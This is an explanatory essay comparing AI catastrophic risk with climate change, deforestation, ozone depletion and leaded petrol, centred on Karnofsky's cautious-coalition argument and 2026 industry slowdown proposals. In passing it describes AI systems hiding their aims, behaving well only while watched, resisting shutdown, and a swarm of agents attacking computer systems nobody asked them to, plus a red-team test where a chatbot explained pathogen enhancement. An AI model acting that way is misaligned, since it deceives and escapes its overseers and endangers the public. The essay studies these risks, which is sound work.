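# AI risk compared with climate change and deforestation: will cautious actors act in time?

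## What is being compared?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does harm on the scale of a whole society, up to and including human extinction. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* traces the comparison with climate change back to the first warnings about superintelligent machines, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. The comparison matters most for the question of whether cautious actors will act soon enough. Cautious actors are the AI companies, governments and other bodies that would give up speed or profit to lower the risk of catastrophe. The answer isn't known yet, so people look at climate change and deforestation, where cautious actors have had decades to try.

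### What people fear from advanced AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Engineers train modern systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, and training can produce a goal that nobody chose. Such a goal is a nuisance in a simple chatbot but a serious worry in a system that plans, writes software and acts online with little supervision, because that system could copy itself, hide its activity or resist shutdown. Some of the loudest warnings come from frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%. Within days, Anthropic's founder, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six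 months.

These are personal judgments, and there is no set of past cases from which to calculate them. In *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026) considers the AI and climate crises similar in nature, but suspects that some people in AI dwell on worst cases to raise the value of their own expertise or shares. Exxon, by contrast, would probably not have boasted in 1972 about what its oil would do to the ice caps.

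Misuse means that a person uses an AI's skill to do harm. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to test a chatbot before release. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist known treatments and how to spread it. Bregman compares this with the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult failed to get Ebola despite having money, trained scientists and a thirty-million-dollar laboratory. The fear is that AI will give the next such group the expertise this one lacked.

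Humans could gradually lose influence without a rogue machine or a terrorist. In Bregman's account, rulers gave their subjects a say because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. Where oil pays for the state instead, rulers need the public less and democracy often withers. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, its owners would be in the same position as those rulers. This could happen even if nobody intended it, through thousands of sensible-looking decisions to let a machine do a job.

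### Why climate change and deforestation are slow collective problems

That last fear resembles the environmental cases most closely. A slow collective problem is a harm that builds up from many actors' choices, where each actor gains from its own contribution and everyone shares the harm. A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue from the electricity, while the warming affects the whole world for centuries. A rancher who clears forest keeps the pasture, while the rest of the region, or the planet, loses rainfall, stored carbon and species. Each power plant or clearing does too little damage on its own to give its owner a reason to stop.

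In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the pseudonymous blogger act65 (2025) describes the incentives as a game between two nations, ranking each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both cut pollution, each gets 3. If both pollute, each gets 2. If only one cuts, it bears the whole expense and gets 1, while the polluter gets 4. Each nation therefore does better by polluting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so two sensible nations end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. A nation that pollutes while the other cuts is free-riding, meaning that it benefits from the other's restraint without restraining itself.

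Over a longer period, act65 argues, the ranking changes. Damage accumulates until each nation values a stable climate more than anything it could gain by polluting alone, so joint restraint scores 4 and solitary pollution only 3. The scores are illustrative, but the change in ranking may explain why nations tend to cooperate on the environment only late, after the damage has persuaded them. act65 expects no such change for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work), because a lead in AI does not wear out with use the way a fishery does, and there may be no second round in which to learn.

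### The dispute

The hopeful side's case can be called the cautious-coalition argument. Some of the actors who matter are cautious, as Holden Karnofsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has stressed. On this view, they will find the danger harder to miss as AI grows more capable, and will then coordinate. Together they will have enough money, computing power and legal authority to restrain everyone else before a catastrophe.

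Doubters reply that all of this has been tried. Scientists warned about climate change and deforestation, and cautious governments and companies organised, but effective action still came after much of the harm. AI companies and governments face the same temptation to leave restraint to others, and they may have far less time. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, says that forty years of effort on the climate have produced a standing scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in funding, and that this is still not enough. It says that only a handful of underfunded national institutes are working to prevent loss of control over AI.

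A reader can accept that people acted late on climate change and deforestation and still hope that cautious actors will act in time on AI. The argument for doubt also requires that whatever delayed action on the environment is present in AI, and most of the disagreement is about that claim.

### Three lags and a point of no return

"Late" is vague, so it helps to split the delay into three parts. Recognition lag is the time from the first credible warning to broad official acceptance that the problem is real. Decision lag runs from that acceptance to a binding rule in force. Effect lag runs from the rule to a measurable fall in the harm.

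Take an invented case. Three hundred farms around a lake use a cheap weedkiller, which washes into the water and kills young fish.

| Year | Event | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | A biologist publishes credible evidence against the weedkiller | |
| 1992 | The governments around the lake accept it | Recognition lag: 12 years |
| 2000 | A binding ban comes into force | Decision lag: 8 years |
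| 2007 | Fish deaths fall measurably | Effect lag: 7 years |

The total delay is 27 years. People forget the effect lag, during which farmers use up old stocks, some cheat, and residue keeps leaching out of the soil. Real rules have an effect lag too. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes how the European Union handed out too many permits when it began trading carbon in 2005, and the price crashed. Regulators had to tighten the cap, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%. A rule, an enforced agreement or a change of practice therefore counts here as corrective action only once it measurably reduces the cause of the harm.

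Whether the ban was in time depends on the point of no return, the moment after which corrective action can no longer prevent the main harm. If in 2004 the breeding stock becomes too small to recover, the lake is lost even though the ban has been law for four years. If that happens in 2015 instead, the same governments, acting just as slowly, save the lake with eight years to spare. If it happens in 1990, they are still arguing about the biologist's evidence when the fish die out.

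Even in the lucky version, fish died for 27 years. So action can be late in two senses. It can come after much of the harm or after the point of no return. Environmental history is mainly evidence about the first, milder kind of lateness, while the fear about AI is mostly about the second. A doubter who moves from one to the other has left out a step in the argument.

Whether cautious actors will act in time would be easier to judge if anyone knew where the point of no return was. Dahlgren observes that both debates revolve around one. Climate scientists describe tipping points, temperatures beyond which further warming sets off irreversible changes, and AI researchers describe the moment when systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates sharply. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate practitioner recalls how people came to see the 1.5°C warming target as a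 single point of no return, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds, some unfolding over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. Much harm from AI could be gradual in the same way, with each step in capability bringing somewhat more fraud or job loss. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, from 2023, allows one big exception, the threshold at which an AI could escape human control, though nobody knows where that threshold lies.

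### Who draws the comparison, and why

By October 2026 the comparison had reached the general press, including The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). People use it for different purposes.

Some comparisons come from climate work and offer lessons for AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists mistakes that AI safety advocates might avoid, such as treating preparation for damage as surrender, or leading with fears that the public does not share. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people named job loss as a concern and only 27% named rogue AI. In Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an energy researcher calls AI "like climate change on steroids" and borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy. Perlo (2025), in *After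 Paris*, asks what AI summits should learn from climate summits whose pledges have failed to avert warming.

Others write from concern about AI and use the climate as a warning about delay. Congdon (2025), in *An Inconvenient Truth*, expects market forces to leave AI safety underfunded and to push developers into an arms race that sidelines their commitments. Congdon thinks AI has had nothing comparable to Al Gore's 2006 film, which gave the climate a focal point. Bregman compares AI sceptics to climate deniers, who retreated from "it isn't warming" to "it isn't us" to "we can't afford to fix it". In Bregman's view, the sceptics are retreating in the same way, from "it only imitates" to "no serious business uses it" to "it's a bubble", but there is less time left to correct the error. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, also argues that time is the real difference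 between the two threats, and that arguing over which is bigger misses this.

A more optimistic group compares AI safety with solar power. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, by the company AE Studio, notes that solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30, and buyers then chose it because it was cheap. Alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, might spread the same way if well-behaved systems also turn out to be better products. AE Studio's best example is a training method that uses human ratings of a model's answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and developers adopted it because customers preferred the results. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, by a member of the AI evaluation group Transluce, makes a similar case for oversight. Testing one AI agent thoroughly can take months of skilled labour. If tools made testing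 cheap, companies might do it voluntarily, and regulators could require it with little resistance.

The idea is probably right for faults that customers encounter. But solar power took around fifty years to fall that far in price, with public subsidy, so the example gives hope only to people who think there is enough time. A commenter on AE Studio's essay made this objection, saying the essay assumes nobody will build an unaligned superintelligence soon. Second Thoughts, which otherwise likes the climate comparison, doubted that safe AI would ever be cheaper than unsafe AI.

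Some climate writers dislike the comparison. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes friends excitedly huddled over a meme about AI extinction, weeks after deadly floods in Nepal that some of them had probably never heard about. In *A human environmentalism*, the veteran climate campaigner McKibben (2026) still ranks the greenhouse effect as by far the biggest threat the world has faced, but he would also "pull the plug" on AI as far as that is still possible.

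### What an analogy can and cannot do

AI is also often compared with nuclear weapons, and scholars have examined that comparison more carefully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the most valuable uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity, in reply to critics who often dismiss such lessons because a warhead is a physical object with one use and AI is software with thousands. The analogy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say precisely how two rivalries differ. It widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for that control because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock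 in American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead would invite the same response. The differences between the technologies can be instructive too. Many of the works conclude that a copy of the international nuclear inspectorate would not suit AI, since inspectors can track uranium far more easily than code.

The climate analogy can likewise suggest mechanisms to check. Free-riding slowed emissions cuts, so does an AI developer that slows down lose customers to a rival? Visible damage eventually moved governments, so would damage from AI be visible, and early enough to matter? Cheap substitutes helped, so does AI have any? Each piece of environmental history is relevant if the answer is yes, but may support the opposite conclusion if it is no.

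An analogy cannot prove an outcome. Hatz passes on two warnings from the nuclear literature: we cannot rerun history to see what would have happened if people had chosen differently, and a single case is too small a sample to generalize from. Environmental history provides several cases, which is better, but they add less evidence than their number suggests because many of the same governments handled them in the same decades. The sample is also skewed, because people remember and study the hazards that grew large. When a regulator quietly refuses to license a chemical in its first year, no one writes about it or counts it as a success for cautious actors. A list of famous environmental disasters will therefore make caution look slower than it usually is, though nobody knows by how much.

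## What is the argument that cautious actors will handle AI safety?

The fullest version of the cautious-coalition argument comes from Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and set out most of it in 2022 and 2023. He wrote it mainly as advice. He mostly claims that there are things cautious actors could do, which is weaker than predicting that they will do them.

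### Racing through a minefield

Karnofsky imagines a company that may be about to build an extremely powerful AI, can't be sure the system is safe, and knows that rivals are close behind. He calls the question of what the company should do the deployment problem, which he distinguishes from the technical problem of alignment. He compares the companies to people racing through a minefield where one mine is big enough to endanger all of them. Running too fast risks stepping on a mine, but a runner who slows down too much leaves the lead to less careful people.

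He suggests six kinds of action. Cautious actors would work on alignment to a higher standard than customers demand, because a system that hides a dangerous aim may still please customers. They would assess the threat, for instance by deliberately training a model to behave dangerously in the laboratory, and show others the results. They would avoid races by making deals with rivals, including mergers. They would share information selectively, publishing what helps others to be safe and guarding what helps others to be powerful. Above all, they would guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who steals them gets a working copy for very little money. They would support global monitoring to detect dangerous projects in time to stop them. And they would deploy safe AI defensively, using it to patch software, speed up safety research and help with the monitoring.

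Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary incentives to produce enough caution. Businesses normally protect themselves against criminals, but a developer of powerful AI might have to keep out a large state's intelligence service. Two companies that both want to slow down might still race because each fears the other, and competition law could forbid them from agreeing to slow down. In 2022 he thought the world was very far from having leaders who understood the danger and were prepared to act on it. When a reader suggested first improving society's institutions, with better voting systems or prediction markets (where people bet on future events), he replied that this could help but that AI might well arrive before the reforms did.

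### Magma and the monitoring agency

In a longer analysis from the same year, Karnofsky imagines how the race might go if advanced AI arrives in a world much like today's. A company called Magma finds that within a year it could build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Magma works alongside the IAIA, an international AI agency that could be anything from a private charity to a treaty body. The agency's main tool is its reputation. It employs respected experts whose advice governments follow by default.

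| Phase | State of the technology | What Magma and the agency do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magma cannot yet trust its most powerful systems | Magma works on alignment and security and makes deals with rivals; the agency monitors projects and spreads good practice |
| 2 | Some systems are both powerful and trustworthy | Both use those systems for research, defence and monitoring, and try to prevent misuse |
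| 3 | Misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat | Governments and developers deal with people who would use AI to seize power |

If somebody else is about to release a dangerous system before the third phase, the agency may call for drastic measures. Governments would then suppress the project by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. Karnofsky's precedents are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that countries phased out to protect the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons are the only environmental precedent, and they fit the military part of the plan rather badly because nobody threatened military force to end their production.

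Karnofsky openly makes two generous assumptions to keep the scenario simple. The first is that Magma and the agency both mean well and do well, and each knows this about the other. The second is that Magma has a head start. The scenario is therefore useful for working out what a careful leader with some spare time should do, but not for predicting whether the leader will be careful or have the time. Karnofsky allows that, as a last resort, it might be right to deploy a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe because others are about to deploy worse ones. He warns that people will be biased towards thinking their own system is the safer one. Every company in the race could also use this excuse.

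### A messy success

In 2023 Karnofsky added a defence of muddling through, called "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field researching the problem stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, but he said he didn't want anyone to relax.

Karnofsky hopes that AI of roughly human ability will turn out to be easy to align. Developers could then set large numbers of trustworthy systems to work on the harder problem of aligning their successors. These systems might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, or a demonstration of danger so clear that governments act. Or they might become so good at closing security holes that ordinary defences could contain even a very capable rogue AI. Karnofsky thinks most successful ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, so even badly flawed safety efforts could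 prevent some harm. His examples are the eradication of smallpox, the subsidies behind cheap solar power and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945.

In most of these examples, people had time to act, which they may not have with AI. Smallpox killed people for centuries before it was eradicated, and solar power took a long time to become cheap. When a bed net fails, one person falls ill and everyone else can mend their nets. The nuclear case is the better comparison for a danger that allows no second attempt, but it is only one case.

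### The argument in five premises

Turned from advice into a prediction, the argument looks like this:

1. The danger becomes visible to the people who could act on it.
2. Cautious actors lead in AI, or outnumber the rest.
3. Making AI safe costs little more than making it dangerous.
4. Cautious actors can restrain everyone else.
5. All of this happens before the point of no return.

A person can find every premise likely and still find the conclusion unlikely. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. These percentages are invented, and multiplying them is somewhat unfair to the argument because the premises are not fully independent. A danger that everyone can see, for example, also makes restraint easier. The conclusion could also hold even if some premises fail.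 If safety required no sacrifice, hardly anyone would need restraining.

The danger from AI is not automatically visible. If an AI behaves well only while its developers could still stop it, they will see nothing wrong during that time. Karnofsky thinks that watching systems in everyday use may not reveal the danger, and that researchers may have to inspect a model's internal workings or build other AIs to audit it. Somebody has to fund that work before any visible damage justifies the expense. People can also disagree about the same evidence, as company leaders did in September 2026.

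Safety that took little extra effort would help a great deal, but Karnofsky finds the situation "nerve-wracking" even if a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one. The risk grows with the number of developers. If ten of them can build the dangerous version, and each independently has a 90% chance of making the extra effort, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. This is a weakest-link problem, one whose outcome depends on the least careful participant rather than on the total effort. Careful behavior by nine participants out of ten would be a triumph in climate policy, but in AI it might be enough only if the nine could stop the tenth or protect everyone from its system.

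### Can safe AI protect people from dangerous AI?

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted this argument in 2022. He argued that even in a world with plenty of safe AI, one out-of-control system might do enormous damage, because attack can be easier than defence. The people who run the safe systems must obey laws and satisfy the public, and they will hesitate to give any AI sweeping powers, while the rogue system has none of these constraints. An effective defence might require measures so extreme that no respectable company or government would take them.

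Karnofsky, who liked the essay, replied that Byrnes had assumed that there is an easy way to cause mass destruction and that only a draconian plan could stop it. There is little historical evidence that such a method exists. Capable people who want widespread destruction occasionally appear, but they haven't succeeded without first gaining a large following or control of a state. If safe AIs greatly outnumber rogue ones, a rogue AI might not try, since it would probably lose, and a fairly small number of surviving humans could be enough to defeat it.

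The reply is a reasonable starting point, but the historical evidence is about humans working without AI, and AI could supply the expertise that the Tokyo cult lacked. Karnofsky's other point, about numbers, is stronger. It depends on safe systems arriving first and spreading widely, so it again depends on who is in the lead.

### Nuclear war or the climate?

A coalition must also want to use its strength. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how it might fail to, in a story about a "production web", a slow collective problem that ends in human extinction. Companies hand their management over to AI, and the automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow. Each board would prefer its AI chief executive to keep checking in. But check-ins take time and rivals have dropped them, so each board tells its AI to go ahead alone, while wishing the other boards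 would stop. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Critch had misdiagnosed the problem. He argued that an AI that really served its board would tell the members where things were heading. If it kept quiet, it would be misaligned, and the remedy would be better alignment. Christiano also thought that competition works too slowly to displace human values. If most of the world reinvests 99% of its income while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well, he estimated, the group's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. (If growth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.) Critch worried that the group would copy its rivals or invest in them long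 before then, because that would be the easiest way to keep up.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the exchange, made the comparison with the climate and pointed out how few governments would have to agree. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had a little over 40% of the world economy and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He wrote that their motive would be "more like avoiding mutual nuclear destruction than cosmopolitan altruistic optimal climate mitigation timing". Leaders have a more immediate personal stake in preventing a nuclear war, which could kill them this year, than in cutting emissions, which mostly helps strangers, many of them not yet born.

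Sammy Martin, who also took part in the discussion, had drawn the same contrast in his study of AI takeover scenarios, using nuclear restraint as the optimistic comparison and climate mitigation as the pessimistic one. He thought it unrealistic that developers would carry on through a series of worsening warning shots, events short of catastrophe that reveal a danger. He compared this to an alternative 1950s in which the superpowers used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so gave them a temporary advantage.

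Critch was not persuaded by this argument. He saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead them to give up control of their technology this century, and that humanity would eventually die out as a result. He saw only about a 3% chance that a single AI or group would seize control of the world. He had lowered both estimates over the previous three years, partly because governments had begun to press for regulation.

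Shulman's nuclear comparison assumes that leaders have AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie to them about an approaching disaster. He argued that good alignment would solve most of the coordination problem, though he allowed that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks. He thought they probably wouldn't. Without trustworthy advisers, leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree about a danger that hasn't yet hurt many people. This is much closer to their position on climate change. So the nuclear comparison supports the cautious-coalition argument mainly if much of the alignment problem is already solved.

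### A leading company asks for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, the head of a frontier developer publicly called for something like Karnofsky's deal between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. He thought this had made little sense in 2023, when models were so simple that studying them for alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the construction of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

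His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that somebody can verify its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
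- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout. Companies would take longer over making each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the call for a slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, and said in an interview released the same day that his company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Both delays required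 a sacrifice from OpenAI, so they are better evidence of caution than a social media post.

However, the supporters didn't all have the same thing in mind. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects their positions. Altman expected progress to stay rapid, but slower than it could be, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Musk doubted that officials could judge a new model and suggested giving competitors a week or two to look for faults in it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. He had earlier proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of organisations controlling it.

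Two powerful figures, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, refused. Zuckerberg told Huamani's readers nothing about a shared limit because he doesn't want one. He thinks each company has the incentive and the legal liability to move at whatever pace is safe for its own models. Huang said that market forces were already doing the job and that no new laws were necessary. Most of the leading American developers were on the cautious side, but a majority isn't enough in a weakest-link problem, where safety depends on the least cautious developer.

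### How much can a leader slow down?

Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down pull ahead. If the safety work takes eighteen months and the lead is twelve months, by his reasoning the companies must either skip six months of the work or bring China into the agreement. Berkowitz found nobody in China who had similarly changed their mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. Limits on chip exports are one of them, and would lengthen the lead, allowing a longer slowdown.

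The physicist Max Tegmark criticised an earlier form of this thinking in 2024. Amodei then favoured what he called an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a decisive lead in powerful AI and use it to win over or contain everyone else. Tegmark called the plan a delusion. He argued that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. He thought developers were much closer to building superhuman AI than to controlling it, so the race would end badly for everyone, including the winner. He preferred that the United States and China each restrict uncontrollable AI at home, out of self-interest, and compete to build useful tools.

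Amodei replies that if careful companies hold back altogether, they hand the technology to authoritarian powers. By 2026 he had moved somewhat closer to Tegmark and now wanted a slowdown and an approach to Beijing. They still disagree about what to do if Beijing says no. Tegmark's objection is strong if alignment is hard, because then it doesn't much matter who develops the technology first. But if alignment is manageable with another year or two of work, a lead provides that time.

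### Who counts as cautious?

In 2022 Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, pointed out how odd the relations between AI companies and their critics would look in another industry. He imagined a single "fossil fuel community" in which oil company staff and environmental campaigners went to the same parties and moved between each other's jobs. AI safety worked like this, with many worried people employed at the companies they were worried about. The usual defence was that the leading developers at least took the danger seriously, and that campaigners who slowed them down or made enemies of them would let companies that cared less take the lead.

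Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more ambitious version of that defence, called the "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic shows a careful practice is possible, recruits and customers reward it and competitors copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always take an interest in the practice after a few such conversations. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

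Mowshowitz treats that admission as the main objection. Anthropic's example encourages rivals to be more careful but also to race towards superintelligence, and if the best current practice is still far too weak, as he believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. An oil company that drills more cleanly than its competitors still adds to the oil supply. The comparison fails in one respect, because a safety method discovered at one AI company can protect the customers of all of them. The size of that benefit depends on whether the methods will work on systems more capable than today's, which nobody has shown yet.

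Others distrust the industry's motive for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the American plan for atomic energy. A sincere leader and a cynical one would ask for the same exemption, because an agreement to slow down and a cartel both require rivals to limit what they produce. This objection would mostly be answered if a public authority wrote and supervised the limits, but the coalition would then have to wait for the government.

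### What a company does alone

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares that wait to two hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to rouse Treebeard, a tree-creature who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree, while an army cuts down his forest. The first government response after the September essay came faster, but it was light. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Meta signed, so a company could evidently join without accepting a coordinated slowdown.

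David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had suggested a simpler test: if OpenAI and Anthropic believed what they said, they could slow down without waiting for the government, and if they didn't slow down, people would know that they wanted favourable regulation. Anthropic partly met this test at the end of November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes two steps: the company will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in the law that would bind everybody.

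The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is a rough measure of free-riding. A company that believes the longer wait is right will do only a sixth to a quarter of it alone, presumably because its competitors would use the remaining weeks to overtake it. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that a short wait may do the leading company little financial harm. Waiting a year or two, which Amodei thought would make the real difference, would do far more financial harm to a company acting alone.

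## How far did action lag behind harm on climate, ozone and leaded petrol?

It is too early to know whether the AI slowdown that companies proposed in 2026 will hold, but climate change, ozone depletion and leaded petrol have long enough histories to measure the delay before action. Measuring it requires some judgment about which warning was the first credible one and when officials accepted it. In the table, a warning counts as credible once experts had publicly explained how the harm would come about, and as accepted once a government or treaty had formally recognised the problem.

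| | Climate change | Ozone layer | Leaded petrol (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 1965 | 1974 | 1925 |
| Official acceptance | 1992 | 1985 | 1973 |
| Binding rule in force | 2005 | 1989 | 1976 |
| Measurable fall | None yet worldwide | About 2000 | 1980 |
| Recognition lag | 27 years | 11 years | 48 years |
| Decision lag | 13 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Effect lag | 21 years so far | 11 years | 4 years |
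| Total | 61 years so far | 26 years | 55 years |
| End of the problem worldwide | No date | About 2066 | 2021 (last country to stop selling it) |

On these dates, the decision lag was the shortest of the three in every case, although slow lawmaking gets much of the blame for late action. Most of the delay on leaded petrol came before officials accepted that there was a problem. On climate change, there was a long delay before acceptance, and there has been another since the first binding rule.

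### Climate change

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees. He had the mechanism right, but his number was somewhat too high. He expected the change to take many centuries and liked the idea of a warmer Sweden, so 1896 is a poor date for the first warning, and counting from it would be unfair to governments.

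In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that burning fossil fuels was changing the air of the whole planet, and that by 2000 the effect on climate might be harmful. The remedy they discussed was scattering bright particles over the ocean to reflect sunlight, and they didn't propose burning less fuel. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubled CO2 would bring about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, which is still close to the accepted figure. The foreword to its report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The recognition lag is 27 years if counted from the 1965 warning, or 13 if that warning is considered too vague and the count starts from the Charney report.

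Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to report to them on climate science. In 1992 they signed a convention that recognised the danger but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for rich countries and took eight years to come into force. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a plan, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

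| Year | Event | CO2 in the air (parts per million) | Fossil CO2 emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's calculation | about 295 | about 1.5 |
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 320 | 11 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 337 | 20 |
| 1988 | Founding of the IPCC | 352 | 22 |
| 1992 | Climate convention | 357 | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 364 | 24 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 401 | 36 |
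| 2026 | Latest projection | 428 | 38 |

The 2026 figures come from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the yearly audit by an international team of scientists. It puts the current carbon dioxide concentration 54% above the pre-industrial level, which implies a pre-industrial level of about 278 parts per million and a total rise of about 150. About half of that rise, 76 parts per million, came after 1988, when governments set up a panel to inform them about climate change.

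Fossil CO2 emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, though the uncertainty range includes a small rise. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the expected fall largely to the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use. Adding peat fires, forest clearing and other land-use changes brings total CO2 emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

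The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) counts all greenhouse gases in its annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares what countries are doing with what their temperature goals require. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about the same as in 2024, according to the summary of the latest edition reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion, four times as much. Many of the 124 are poor countries that had little to cut, so it would be unfair to call all of the increase free-riding, but it adds to warming regardless.

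UNEP declared in October 2026 that the world could no longer keep warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. Human activity has already caused roughly 1.4°C of warming. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then comes back down by 2100, with about an even chance of success. That path requires countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their current pledges add up to cuts of 11 to 15%.

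UNEP's figures also show the effects of waiting. Five more years at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. The new, looser target needs cuts of 5.7% a year, whereas cuts averaging 5.0% a year from 2019 would have met the old one. The new target also depends on removing some 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, more than eight years' worth of present fossil emissions. The Global Carbon Project finds that, excluding tree planting and other conventional methods, the world now removes less than half an hour's worth of those emissions a year.

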